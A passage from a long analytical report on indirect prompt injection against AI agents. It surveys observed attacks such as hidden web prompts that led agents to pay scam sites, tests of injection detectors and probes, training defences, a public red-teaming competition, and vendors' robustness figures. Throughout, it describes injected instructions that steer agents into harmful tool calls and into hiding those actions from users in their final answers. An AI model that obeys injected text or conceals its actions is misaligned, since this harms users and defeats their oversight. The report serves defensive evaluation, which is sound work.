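To test the payment site, Zscaler gave an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, in a sandbox with no real money at risk. Four of the 26 models tested (15%) paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama. This figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that would succeed or of deployed agents that would pay, since many agents have no payment tool and others need approval before using one.

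In the DeBank test, none of the models accepted the fake site when they also had the real one to compare it with. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small sum the site requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had sent it.

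Zscaler nevertheless claimed that its test demonstrated "measurable real-world impact." An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), went further and stated that the campaigns had caused financial losses, which Zscaler's findings do not establish. Defenders who count entries in incident databases should check what the original researchers observed. Adding up vendors' cases also risks double counting, because a site selling running shoes appears in both the Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler lists.

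Criminals seem to be taking an interest in prompt injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen injection tools sold by subscription on closed criminal forums. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect customers, but they are weak evidence that the tools work.

Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Forcepoint and Proofpoint all sell security products, and Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler promote theirs alongside their findings. Google has interests on both sides, since it sells security services and also wants people to trust its AI. These interests are more likely to affect the severity ratings and forecasts than the basic observations, because other researchers can inspect a malicious page. Admissions that weaken a company's own case deserve particular weight, such as the admission that no attack on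 ad reviewers has been confirmed to succeed.

### Priorities for the invoice assistant

For the invoice assistant, email should be the first priority. EchoLeak succeeded against a similar product with a single email, and Google's scan covered the web, so its results are no reason to worry less about attacks sent by email. Browser extensions would matter if the assistant ran in a browser, but the company has much more control over which extensions its staff install than over who sends them invoices.

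If the company later gave the assistant a payment tool, a spending limit alone would be poor protection. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the fraudulent sites may ask for only a few dollars to stay within agents' limits and avoid fraud alerts. Banker recommends human approval for every financial transaction.

Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that the impact of an attack grows with the agent's privileges, and that a browser AI that can only summarise is low-risk. That is sensible as long as showing links and images in the chat window counts as a privilege, since Copilot leaked data while it appeared to be answering questions.

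## Why text classifiers miss instructions that look harmless

A common first defence for an agent that reads email is a text classifier that checks each message before it reaches the agent. Microsoft had one, and the EchoLeak attack got past it. Better training would help such classifiers stop more attacks, but whether an instruction is an attack depends partly on information outside the text.

### How a classifier works

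Developers usually build a classifier from a small language model that has already learned general patterns of language. They adjust it until its scores match the labels on examples of attacks and harmless text. Because they train it on attacks that people have already collected, the classifier learns what past attacks looked like. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined three detectors of this kind, all based on BERT, an early language model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

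The finished classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a text counts as an attack. One way to choose it is to score a batch of harmless texts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. That fixes the false-positive rate at 1%, but only for texts like the ones in the batch.

Another way to set the threshold is to try many values on labelled examples and keep the one that gives the best results. Shire and Kim (2026) did this in *PIDS-Bench* after training the same classifier five times from different random starting points. The best threshold was 0.01 for one version and 0.904 for another, although all five performed about equally well. A score of 0.3 from such a classifier therefore doesn't mean a 30% chance of an attack.

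In the invoice assistant, the classifier would sit between the mailbox search and the model. It would receive the text of one invoice, without the user's request or any information about the sender beyond what the invoice contained. Ordinary software would then block the invoice or add it to the model's context. Some products use a classifier only as a first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the whole conversation.

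### The same sentence can carry either label

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that obeys this sentence when the user has asked for a summary has fallen for an injection, but it should obey if the user has told it to do whatever the document asks. The sender also matters, since a request for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

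This puts a limit on any classifier that sees only the text. Suppose the same sentence turns up many times, and in a share q of those cases nobody with authority wanted the agent to act on it. The classifier receives identical input every time. If it flags the sentence, it is wrong in the authorised cases, a share of 1 − q. If it passes the sentence, it is wrong in the unauthorised cases, a share of q. Flagging at random doesn't help. If the classifier flags the sentence with probability p, then

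error = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

This is linear in p, so it is lowest at one end, where the classifier either always flags the sentence or never does. The error is therefore at least min(q, 1 − q), the smaller of the two shares. When the two kinds of case are equally common, the classifier is wrong half the time, which agrees with Pant and colleagues' formula when TV is zero.

Even when this limit is low, a classifier that reaches it may miss every attack. If one such sentence in a hundred is unauthorised, a classifier can get its error down to 1%, but only by passing all of them. More training examples would not change this, but knowing the sender or the user's request could.

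The limit matters only for wording that honest people also use. Legitimate invoices almost never contain a command to ignore all previous instructions, so q is close to 1 for that sentence and a classifier can flag it with few false alarms. The rest of an invoice may also give the attacker away, but the attacker writes that text too and can make it look ordinary.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested injection detectors on emails whose wording gives little sign of an attack. They generated 4,200 pairs of work emails to an assistant's user. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which in one email claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply and in the other made no such claim. They then measured how well two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's family of injection detectors, could tell the two kinds of email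 apart.

Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example (here, an email claiming authority) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The result is a slightly unfair measure of the detectors, since Meta did not train them to detect claims of authority. But a detector that flagged every such claim would still not distinguish the true ones from the false. It also could not determine whether the user had asked for a summary or for replies to be sent. If the user had asked for replies, the assistant should have answered both versions.

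Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the argument from classifiers to the agent itself. Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has the same evidence. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the circumstances that would make it appropriate. Whatever rule the agent follows, it will take the action equally often in both, so a stricter rule that blocks more attacks also blocks more legitimate actions. The proof doesn't establish that a given agent will ever face such a pair. A company can often tell the two situations apart by verifying the sender's identity, checking a claim against its records or asking the user.

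### Three released detectors

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) has the most detailed test of how often classifiers miss harmless-looking instructions in practice. Biswas tested three detectors as their makers had released them: ProtectAI-v2, and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Biswas set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, and kept it there for every other test.

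The main test used ordinary emails and tables with one instruction added at the end. In 60 cases, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation. In another 150, which Biswas calls "hijacks", it changed the form of the model's answer without adding anything harmful, for example by having the model translate it or replace words with emoji. The detectors also scored 778 emails and tables with no added instruction, and 396 jailbreak prompts.

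| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Harmful-looking embedded instructions missed | Harmless-looking embedded instructions missed | Ordinary documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14% | 65% | 69% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1% | 22% | 69% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 8% | 90% | 97% | 2.7% |

The detectors were good at recognising jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks in their training data. The larger Prompt Guard also caught most of the scams and misinformation. But the false-negative rates on the harmless-looking instructions were 69%, 69% and 97%.

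As the last column shows, the 1% false-positive rate on short prompts did not carry over to documents. Biswas then reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged only 1% of the ordinary documents. At those thresholds, the larger Prompt Guard missed 96% of the harmless-looking instructions, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99%, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed all of them. No threshold could have made ProtectAI-v2 reliable on this test, because its AUROC was 0.42, meaning that ordinary documents tended to score higher than attacked ones.

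### Payload against placement

Biswas ran another experiment to find out what the detectors were responding to. It varied the instruction's wording (harmful or harmless) and its placement (alone or inside a document). A detector that recognises injection itself should score an instruction higher inside somebody else's document than alone. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, inside a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, inside a document |
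|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The score fell in five of the six comparisons when the instruction was placed inside a document. The exception was the larger Prompt Guard's score for harmless wording, which rose by 0.004. That rise doesn't help detection, because one in seven ordinary documents scores above the detector's threshold. Prompt Guard seems to respond mainly to harmful content. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless wording a fairly high score on its own, but the surrounding document lowered it. Biswas found that the instruction scored 0.007 in 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 in meaningless padding of the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

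### How confident the misses were

Biswas's results suggest that sending uncertain cases to a person would not catch the missed attacks, because they did not look uncertain. Their average scores ranged from roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Biswas summarises this in a severity measure, the average of one minus the score over all missed attacks, which was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to calculate it. The low scores themselves are better evidence, because a high severity can reflect a low threshold. The larger Prompt Guard's threshold was only 0.004, so anything it missed would have had a severity above 0.996.

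Biswas also shows why a detector can pass a standard quality check despite this problem. Expected calibration error compares a detector's scores with how often texts are attacks, averaged over all the texts. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N texts, those misses add at most m/N to the error, which is negligible when attacks are rare. On the harmful-looking instructions, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.06 over all texts and 0.91 over the attacks alone. The 0.91 mostly reflects the low scores the attacks received, but a buyer who saw only the 0.06 would not know about those low scores.

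To test whether the missed instructions would have worked, Biswas gave the documents to two small Qwen models from 2024 with no other defence. The models followed the added instruction in 41% and 43% of the documents. Instructions that a detector had missed worked about as often as those it had caught, so there was no sign that the detectors were stopping the more dangerous ones. The two larger detectors had missed between 53% and 68% of the instructions that worked, and the smallest had missed nearly all of them.

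These results come from a single author who used 210 attacks, all from one public collection and all placed at the end of the text. The documents were also very short, with a median length of 19 tokens. The success rates of 41% and 43% are weak evidence about current models, which are much larger and have had more training against injection.

The labels also treat translation inconsistently. Biswas left out other instructions in the collection, such as requests to recommend a book, because a detector might be right to pass them. The paper gives translating a response as another example of a harmless instruction, yet it counts translation among the hijacks. This is hard to avoid, since a request to translate is an attack only if the user didn't want a translation, and the detectors had no information about what the user wanted. Some of their misses are therefore better explained by the same-text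 limit than by poor engineering. Still, the detectors couldn't tell attacked documents from ordinary ones at a usable false-positive rate, which is a weakness for anyone relying on them.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also flag more harmless text. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure those false alarms. They trained three classifiers and tested them alongside four released ones. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

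That classifier flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections about subjects such as security, system prompts and the behaviour of AI models, and 48% of 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had written to be difficult. They chose both sets to provoke false alarms, so neither figure predicts the rate in a normal mailbox. False alarms of this kind would matter most to a company's own security team, whose mail is full of such language.

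Classifiers appear to miss these attacks largely because they rely on vocabulary. Shire and Kim also tried a list of suspicious phrases, which caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. The trained classifiers seem to have a similar problem, since they flag harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. Biswas's detectors missed attacks that were worded like ordinary work.

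Adjusting the threshold did not solve this. Shire and Kim wanted an F1 score of at least 0.95 with no more than 10% of the public security-related prompts flagged. None of their three classifiers met both targets at any threshold. The lowest average share of these prompts flagged while meeting the F1 target was 23%. In one training run of the best classifier, 32% of the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, well within the range of scores for real attacks.

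More training data helped only on the prompts that resembled it. When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples containing security language, the false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on public ones. Examples from the public collections might have worked better, but Shire and Kim did not test this. A company therefore has reason to measure false alarms on its own mail, because a vendor's test set may resemble the vendor's training data.

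Agents face another problem because tools often return text in a structured format such as JSON. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts that are hard to classify and put them in JSON, surrounded them with other text, or added an official-sounding opening. Their best classifier then wrongly flagged 81% of them.

### Ten attacks in a million documents

False alarms outnumbered real attacks in the earlier example of 10,000 documents. The problem gets worse when attacks are rarer and the classifier has the error rates that Biswas measured. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, ten of which contain an attack. A classifier with a false-negative rate of 69% catches about three attacks and misses about seven. The number of false alarms depends on which false-positive rate one uses for the larger Prompt Guard model.

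| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Attacks caught, on average | False alarms | Alerts for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as measured on short prompts | 69% | 3.1 | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 14.5%, as measured on documents | 69% | 3.1 | 145,000 | 47,000 |
| 1%, after resetting the threshold on documents | 96% | 0.4 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

On documents, the company would get the results in the second row or, after resetting the threshold, the third. In either case, a person reviewing the alerts would be unlikely to stay attentive long enough to recognise a real attack. A buyer who read that the threshold was set at 1% might expect the results in the first row, but Biswas did not find that combination on documents.

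This happens with strong detectors too. Shire and Kim's best classifier catches nearly all the attacks in its own ordinary test data, but they calculate that only 7% of its alerts would be correct if one text in a thousand were an attack.

### Reading the model instead of the text

Several groups have tried to detect injections from the internal vectors of the agent's model. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these vectors as input instead of the text. It adds little computation because the model has to compute the vectors anyway. The vectors also depend on the user's request, so the same sentence can produce different vectors in different tasks. A probe can in principle use that difference, which is unavailable to a classifier given only the text.

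Anthropic already runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). Kale and Vishwanath built probes for six open models using attacks from AgentDojo. On the usual kind of test, standard probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a baseline with no access to the model's internals scored 0.91 to 0.98 using seven numbers, such as how far the conversation had gone and how long the latest tool output was. AgentDojo's injections appear at predictable points and usually make the text longer, so a probe can do well on the test without detecting the injection itself.

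Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with two harmless cases. One was the same moment in the same task without the injection, and the other contained a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. A probe trained on the usual data flagged 59% of the clean moments and 95% of the harmless notices. Adding cases like these to the training data reduced those rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, the new probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

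These results are for applications that the probe had seen in training. In new applications, its false-alarm rate stayed low, but at its default threshold it caught only 58% of plainly worded attacks, compared with 89% for the probe trained on the usual data. This is worrying because the sentence in the fifth invoice is plainly worded. The improved training data also cut an ordinary text classifier's false-alarm rate on the harmless notices from 81% to 4%, so part of the benefit comes from choosing better examples and does not require access to the model.

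Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, studied a different signal, the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier part of the text as it works. An existing method, Attention Tracker, is based on the assumption that an injection shifts attention from the user's instruction to the outside data. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts but fell to 0.57, close to guessing, on AgentDojo, where the agent reads long tool outputs.

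Kawasaki and Lee raised the figure to 0.94 with a classifier trained on agent data to select and weight attention signals. In the one model they examined closely, about 42% of these signals moved opposite to the direction Attention Tracker expects. But they had only 51 AgentDojo cases for training and testing combined, and when they trained the classifier on other datasets, it scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo. A company using this method would need training examples from its own agents.

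There is also some doubt about what such signals measure. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) applied five methods to two open models and separated successful attacks from those the model resisted. PIShield, a probe trained to recognise that an injection is present, was better at detecting failed attacks. On the Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. Attention Tracker showed the opposite pattern, with 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones.

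Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to notice and refuse, while a subtle one can influence the answer without being recognised. A presence detector would then be weakest on the attacks most likely to work. However, the successful and failed attacks also differed in wording and type, which may explain part of the gap. Gupta and Tembey also put every attack in a short prompt that clearly separated the task from the outside content, which may be why Attention Tracker did much better in their tests than on AgentDojo.

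Probes require access to the model's internal computations, so a company that uses a model through an ordinary API has to rely on the supplier to run them. None of the three groups tested the probes against attackers trying to defeat them.

### The case for keeping classifiers

Nasr and colleagues found that detectors that did well on fixed tests failed under adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may account for most attempts on the open web, judging by a limited search by Google.

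Classifiers are good at stopping attacks that resemble earlier ones. Biswas's detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreak prompts, and the larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of the harmful-looking embedded instructions. A company can add a classifier without changing the agent's model, and even if it blocks only crude attacks, it leaves fewer for the other defences.

They also use little enough computing time to serve as a first filter. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that a second check by a language model takes about a second. Checking all million documents in the earlier example would take 278 hours of computing time. Checking only the 145,000 that the larger Prompt Guard flagged would take 40 hours, which is practical even though no person could review that many. However, the seven attacks that the filter missed would never reach the second check.

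A larger model may also be a better classifier. Biswas asked a Qwen model with seven billion parameters whether each text contained an injection, and set its threshold on short prompts as before. It missed 80.5% of the harmless-looking instructions, which is worse than two of the small detectors. But it flagged only 0.1% of ordinary documents, and its AUROC was 0.909, so it usually ranked attacked documents above ordinary ones. Its threshold was too high for documents. A company could lower it after testing the model on its own mail, and would then catch more attacks but get more false alarms. AUROC is an average over all thresholds, so we can't tell from 0.909 how many attacks the model would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

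A language model used as a judge can follow instructions in the text it is judging. When Biswas added text addressed to the judge, its miss rate on a smaller set of attacks rose from 71% to 81%. Like the small detectors, the judge also saw the document without the user's request. Reviewers that compare a proposed action with that request have more information.

For the invoice assistant, a classifier is worth having if the company uses its alerts to block obvious attacks and to choose documents for a second check. The invoice that asks for the bank-details file would probably score low, so a low score should not make the company trust an invoice more or give the assistant more freedom to send the file.

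## How often current models still obey injected instructions

Injected instructions that get past a classifier do no harm unless the model follows them. The small models in Biswas's test followed more than 40% of them. Current models do much better on some tests, though not on all. In September 2026, Anthropic published two results for Claude Fable 5.1. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time on a benchmark of known attacks, while an automated attacker that had practised on a set of coding tasks succeeded in 57% of its attempts on those tasks.

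### Training a model to resist

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, an approach that OpenAI researchers named the instruction hierarchy in 2024. In the training conversations, a low-ranked text, such as a tool result, contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and the model learns to answer as if that instruction were absent. The training set must also include cases where the model should use information from lower-ranked text, since the invoice assistant still has to take dates from sentences such as "Please pay by 30 June."

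StruQ, a method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from data. Software deletes those tokens from incoming documents before the model reads them, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developer then trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, where the correct answer ignores them. A later method, SecAlign, gives each example two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second.

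Both methods use examples prepared in advance. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning to train the agent on whole tasks while a second model attacks it. The attacker earns a reward when the agent follows its injected instructions, and the agent earns one when it finishes the user's task without following them.

All of this training reduces the model's average probability of obeying an injected text, across the texts that the developer or the automated attacker produced. A real attacker needs only one text that the model is still likely to obey, and can search for it after training has ended. Pant and colleagues proved that nothing inside a model can guarantee consistent decisions across all encodings, which is a further reason not to expect a guarantee that a model will resist every injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may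 never be fully solved.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

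The competition had 41 scenarios, each with an honest user's task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker had to get the assistant to take. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a contract deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Real attackers seldom know so much, but a skilled one could still exceed the reported rates, which are averages over all participants, including beginners. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the participants' extra knowledge that the rates are an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

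In 34 of the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of the attack. Users tend to read only that answer, since the full log of an agent's actions is long and tedious. In the other seven scenarios, only the action counted. Ordinary software checked for the action, and a language model scored the answer for concealment.

The concealment rule makes the headline rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer. Only 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, which implies it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. If the invoice assistant sends out the bank details and then tells the user, the user can warn the bank, but the details have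 already been sent.

The models also look more vulnerable when results are counted by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, like the invoice assistant, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

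Gray Swan then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, and none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Different companies' models therefore seem to share some weaknesses, so switching suppliers would not necessarily stop an attack.

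One of the 13 models was SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained with the SecAlign method. It was one of the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. This is weak evidence against SecAlign, because the models also differ in size, age and many other ways.

### Replaying known attacks on newer models

Developers publish most of their own figures in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from a later set of competition scenarios. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on many models and replayed them. The September card for Fable 5.1 uses a larger version of the benchmark.

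| Card and benchmark | Model | Safeguards | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | None added | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | None added | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Whatever its public service includes | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | None specific to injection | 0.1% | 1.0% |
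| September | Claude Opus 5 | None specific to injection | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | None specific to injection | 0.6% | 6.5% |

Opus 5 appears twice, and its 15-attempt rate more than doubled in under six weeks. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% in July, as reported by The Decoder, to 6.5%. The most likely reason is that the new scenarios and attacks were harder to resist. In the September tests, Anthropic's general safety classifiers could also pass some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this made little difference on this benchmark.

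The breakdown by task is encouraging for the invoice assistant. Within 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% when it operated a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools. However, people had devised these attacks against other models, and nobody adjusted them for Fable 5.1.

### Browser agents with and without safeguards

Anthropic also tests its models as browser agents, using attacks from professional testers and making ten attempts in each scenario. The table gives results with thinking enabled, so the model writes out reasoning before it acts. Auto mode is a product setting that combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that can block tool calls.

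| Model and card | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Scenarios lost, no injection safeguards | Scenarios lost, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July) | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (July) | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

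The Decoder described Opus 5's zero result as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software. That result applies to the product with auto mode on. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 doesn't get that protection, and the model failed 11 scenarios without it.

If the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, finding no failures among them is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 2.3%. The testers also didn't tune their attacks to auto mode. According to the September card, they developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones.

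The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is still large, and it appears in the model alone. A developer can therefore greatly reduce how often a model obeys injected instructions from one version to the next. But Anthropic changed many things at once, so the figures can't isolate the effect of training against injection.

### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

The clearest evidence that a low rate depends on the attacker comes from Anthropic's coding tests. They use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios. Shade then gets 200 attempts against the new model on each of the same scenarios. In the September card, Anthropic reports results for the existing Shade and for a version that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. All figures below are with thinking enabled.

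| Model | Existing attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 of 40 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the existing attacker, but it did considerably worse against the stronger one. Probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters for both models. They barely changed the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, because an attacker with 200 tries could still succeed in almost every scenario.

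Anthropic regards this as a stress test because the attacker practises on the test tasks themselves. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated failures may give them away. That fairly describes attacks on one company's private agent, but it applies less well to a widely sold coding assistant, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In the stronger test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Still, users who choose Fable 5.1 get Opus 4.8's weaker resistance on some requests.

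The same arrangement makes Anthropic's two cards hard to compare. In July, Anthropic reported 0.56% for Opus 5 against the existing attacker. The September figure is 2.68%, but Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests behind that figure.

### Why the figures do not make a ranking

Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% in the competition and Opus 5's 0.2% on the July benchmark aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. The competition counted every attempt, including weak ones, usually required concealment, and ran most models with thinking off. The benchmark replays attacks that Gray Swan already knew to be effective, with thinking on. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against Opus 4.5, the unchanged model's rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%.

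Models in the same benchmark table are not compared on equal terms. Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards against injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Models that contestants attacked directly also tend to do worse on the benchmark built from those attacks, because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models in September for that reason.

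Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In the test where the agent operates a screen, the July card lists a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking. The corrected figure, from September, is 3.57%, about nine times as high.

Large gaps between models on the same attacks probably reflect real differences, but a gap of one percentage point is very weak evidence that one model is more resistant than another. On the September benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Unequal safeguards are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because any extra safeguards would have helped the other companies' models.

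None of these rates can be applied to a newer model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports gains in coding, reasoning and vision, but these are little evidence of resistance to injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks against it (a correlation of −0.31, not statistically significant). Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet attacks succeeded against it in about eight times as many browser scenarios. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 each need their own test results, with the number of attempts and the safeguards stated.

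### What repeated attempts do to a rate

A buyer who knows the success rate for one attempt might try to work out the rate for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

According to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen with no added safeguards. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

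The formula fails because the 17.8% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. If each attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. As k grows, this approaches the share of scenarios in which an attack can work at all. For example, if attacks never work in three of 14 scenarios and succeed 22.7% of the time in the other 11, the average success rate for one attempt is 17.8%. After 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all 11, or 78.6% of the 14. Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, so the published figure probably means that attacks succeeded in 11 of them, though the real success rates will have varied more than in this example.

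Successful attacks were even more concentrated for Opus 5. In the July test where it operated a screen, Anthropic recorded about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All of them came from one of the 14 scenarios (7%), where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 tries would be expected to break about 66% of scenarios.

The average rate therefore overstates the danger in most scenarios and understates it in a few. The invoice company can't tell from published rates which kind of scenario its own assistant presents, and can find out only by testing it. If the model is weak at this particular task, a criminal who sends a few dozen invoices will probably succeed, but otherwise even hundreds may fail.

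Attacks on different customers of the same product are also correlated. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. An email that works on one customer's assistant is likely to work on many of the others, so it could affect many more customers than the one that a 0.1% success rate suggests. That rate is an average over many different attacks, most of which fail almost everywhere.

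## Limiting what the agent may do and when it must ask

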